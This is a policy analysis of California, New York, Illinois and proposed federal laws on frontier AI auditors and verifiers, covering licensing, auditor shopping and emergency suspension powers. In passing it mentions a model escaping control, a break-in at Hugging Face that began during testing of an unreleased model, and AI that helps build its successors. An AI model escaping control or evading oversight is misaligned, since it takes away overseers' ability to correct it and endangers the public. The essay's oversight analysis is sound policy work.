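### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations". These organisations must show expertise in assessing AI risks. Working groups will help identify standards, and each designated organisation will report annually to the agency and the legislature. The second law, AB 1405, creates a state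 registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports.

Neither law appears to give an auditor the final say on a threshold. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill a voluntary framework. An earlier version offered developers an incentive to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, which was probably wise because a lenient certifier could have sold developers legal protection. Without the presumption, though, developers gain little from volunteering except a better reputation.

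The state may also struggle to find applicants. The head of Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names as the bill's source, says there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

Newsom also appointed a group of experts to report in November. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they were to recommend whether leading developers must accept embedded evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Either measure would produce better evidence, but the developer could still be the one to decide whether a threshold had been crossed.

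New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Maldonado notes that amendments in March 2026 replaced its definition of a frontier model with California's. The law also sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and that office could one day employ its own testers. For now, developers in New York apply their own thresholds.

Illinois uses the same definition in SB 315 and adds annual outside audits from 2028. These audits can show whether a developer kept its promises, but often long after the decisions that mattered. If each leading model stays in first place for about seven weeks, around seven models will hold the top spot between one audit and the next.

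### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the most detailed federal proposal on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and have revenue above $50 million would have to publish a framework explaining which thresholds they use and how they assess their models against them. An outside auditor would report each year on whether the developer had substantially complied. This is close to California's approach, but the bill would also have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including the parts about thresholds.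 The department might be able to use that power to write shared thresholds.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Deciding whether to approve a model is different from deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. A verifier could conclude that a model was capable of Critical-level cyberattacks and still approve it because its safeguards were strong and its benefits large. It could also reject a weaker model with poor safeguards. The approval decision may be closer to what the public cares about, but it requires a private firm to weigh economic benefits against possible deaths, which is a political judgement.

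Under the bill's strongest power, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

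A provisional order would take effect as soon as the secretary served it and could last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer would get a decision within 30 days of asking. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. It would stay in force during a court challenge unless the judge suspended it.

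Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Six weeks of defiance would cost $420 million, less than the $600 million that a delay might cost in lost sales. But anyone who wilfully violated the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, and executives would be less willing to risk that than a fine.

This is a good emergency procedure. It allows a quick interim finding, requires written reasons for a final one, keeps the safeguards in place during an appeal, and covers internal use. But a capability threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards before danger is imminent. In August, with Astra unreleased and under tighter controls, a secretary could reasonably have found no imminent risk, leaving the determination with OpenAI.

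The bill may change a great deal before a vote. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed an earlier draft. The July text would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline on 19 November, but not the full text, and that the outline would let more protective state laws survive.

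Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would add audits for AI that helps build its successors, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Two other bills would involve the government more directly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to have developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident.

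Lieu's bill shows that a legal trigger can easily miss the incidents it is meant to catch. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began during a test of an unreleased model.

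The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed it, and that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored its auditor would not break the law unless it had also made the same commitment in a framework that California can enforce.

### Licensed auditors

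The FRONTIER Act describes the licensed-auditor model in more detail than any of the state laws. An under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license the auditors. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new models. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry.

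The developer would then choose and hire a verifier. For the annual compliance audit, the bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the result. For verifiers, it mostly leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the department.

A senior official at the verifier would sign each report to certify that it was accurate and complete, that the verifier was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules, but nobody would certify that a model was below a capability threshold.

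The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. This improves on current contracts because the developer couldn't edit the version the government saw. If new capabilities invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to say so within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours.

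The developer would have to describe how it planned to carry out the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, but the department's rules could add that requirement.

A verifier could lose its licence for submitting a misleading plan, failing to follow its plan, losing its independence or letting its methods become obsolete. It could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short of the risk standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

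The bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Small evaluation organisations might refuse the work without some protection, but with this much, a careless verifier would have little to lose except its licence.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

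Under this arrangement, each verifier proposes its own tests, so a developer could easily compare them and hire the verifier whose tests its models were most likely to pass. A verifier looking for clients would have a reason to propose easy tests. The department would set a minimum standard when it approved each plan, but verifiers could compete by proposing tests that barely exceed it.

The threat of losing a licence would do little to deter leniency, because the catastrophes that would expose it are rare. If a lenient verifier's clients had a 2% chance each year of causing one, the verifier would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without being caught. If the department had licensed only two verifiers, it would also hesitate to revoke one's licence, since every developer would then have to use the other.

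Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a trial in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

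Repeating an AI assessment would settle fewer disputes than repeating a smoke measurement, because judging whether a model can help a novice make a weapon is much harder than measuring smoke. The payment and assignment rules would still work well for AI. The department could assign verifiers to developers, collect the fees and repeat a sample of the tests. The FRONTIER Act already includes part of this, since it would let the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings.

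Verifiers would also need access to the developer's models and computing power. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to an article on the *California is deciding who may verify AI* page of the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. It spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. A law could require developers to supply these resources, so that a verifier wouldn't owe them a favour.

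One drawback of compulsory audits is that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio. Voluntary evaluators, who can investigate anything that looks odd, would still be useful alongside licensed ones.

### Four bodies on the five tests

The table's ratings are based on existing powers for the Commission, the July text of the FRONTIER Act for the commerce secretary and verifiers, and SB 813 for California's organisations.

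| Test | European Commission | US commerce secretary | Licensed verifier | California's designated organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Partial. Governments and the European Parliament choose commissioners for five years. | Weak. The president can dismiss the secretary at will. | Weak. The government licenses it, but the developer chooses it. | Partial. The state designates them, but developers needn't hire them. |
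| Money | Strong. The EU budget pays. | Strong against developers, weaker against politicians. | Weak. The developer pays. | Unclear until the state sets its rules. |
| Access to information | Strong for models on the EU market. | Partial. The secretary's department can see full reports but relies largely on verifiers for evidence. | Strong. The developer must supply records, staff and systems. | Weak. Access depends on the developer's agreement. |
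| Freedom to publish | Partial. It needs no consent but must protect trade secrets. | Partial. Final orders are public, with redactions; provisional ones needn't be. | Partial. The government sees everything, but the developer publishes a redacted version. | Partial. They report annually to the agency and legislature. |
| Authority | Strong. It can restrict a model and fine its developer. | Strong, but only for an imminent catastrophe. | Weak. It can recommend and refer. | None over a developer. |

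The Commission does best, mainly because it already has the power to demand evidence and act on it. But it has no duty to decide and no published thresholds for particular dangers. New York's office, Illinois's auditors and the accord's auditors have no authority to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, so they would also fail the last test.

### The case against a statutory decider

Legislation is slow. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its rules, and the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on a client. The first compulsory assessment could easily come 18 months after the bill became law. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

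Legal definitions also become outdated. Maldonado writes that no model on the market had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose it in 2023. Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will have done so by 2030. More efficient training could also produce dangerous models that stay below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the department raise the threshold but not lower it, so it couldn't extend the law to those models.

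Agencies can usually update a definition faster than legislatures can amend a law. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that recent US court decisions have made it easier to challenge an agency's interpretation of its powers.

A law can avoid much of this delay by using computing power only to establish who must report. Determining that a model has crossed a capability threshold is a decision about that one model, so it doesn't need a new rule each time. The secretary's provisional orders would work this way, and a statute could let a deciding body make interim findings on thresholds just as quickly.

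Politicians may also interfere. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to consult the under secretary before issuing an order, but wouldn't need that official's agreement. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised punishment, but could also let one reluctant secretary prevent the federal government from acting.

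In February 2026, the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. A president's cabinet secretary would find such pressure much harder to resist than a state legislature would.

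A statute can make political interference visible, even if it cannot prevent it entirely. It could give the decision-maker a fixed term and require a published answer to every referral within a few days. A secretary who chose not to act on a verifier's warning would then have to sign the refusal. The EU could do the same for alerts from its scientific panel.

A statutory body would also compete with everyone else for scarce experts. The FRONTIER Act seems to allow for a shortage, since the duty to hire a verifier wouldn't begin until one was available, and would never begin if no organisation qualified. One public team serving every developer would need fewer specialists than several competing verifiers, and licensing creates more jobs for specialists without training any.

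Industry's main complaint is cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December event that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses. Based on its own assumptions, the association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster.

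Conflicting rules are a better reason to have one decider per country than to have none. A verifier requirement that starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would affect few small businesses. A law can also cover foreign companies that sell in the jurisdiction, as the EU's does, so domestic developers needn't be the only ones to bear the cost. Such a law would be less effective against a foreign model whose weights anyone can download.
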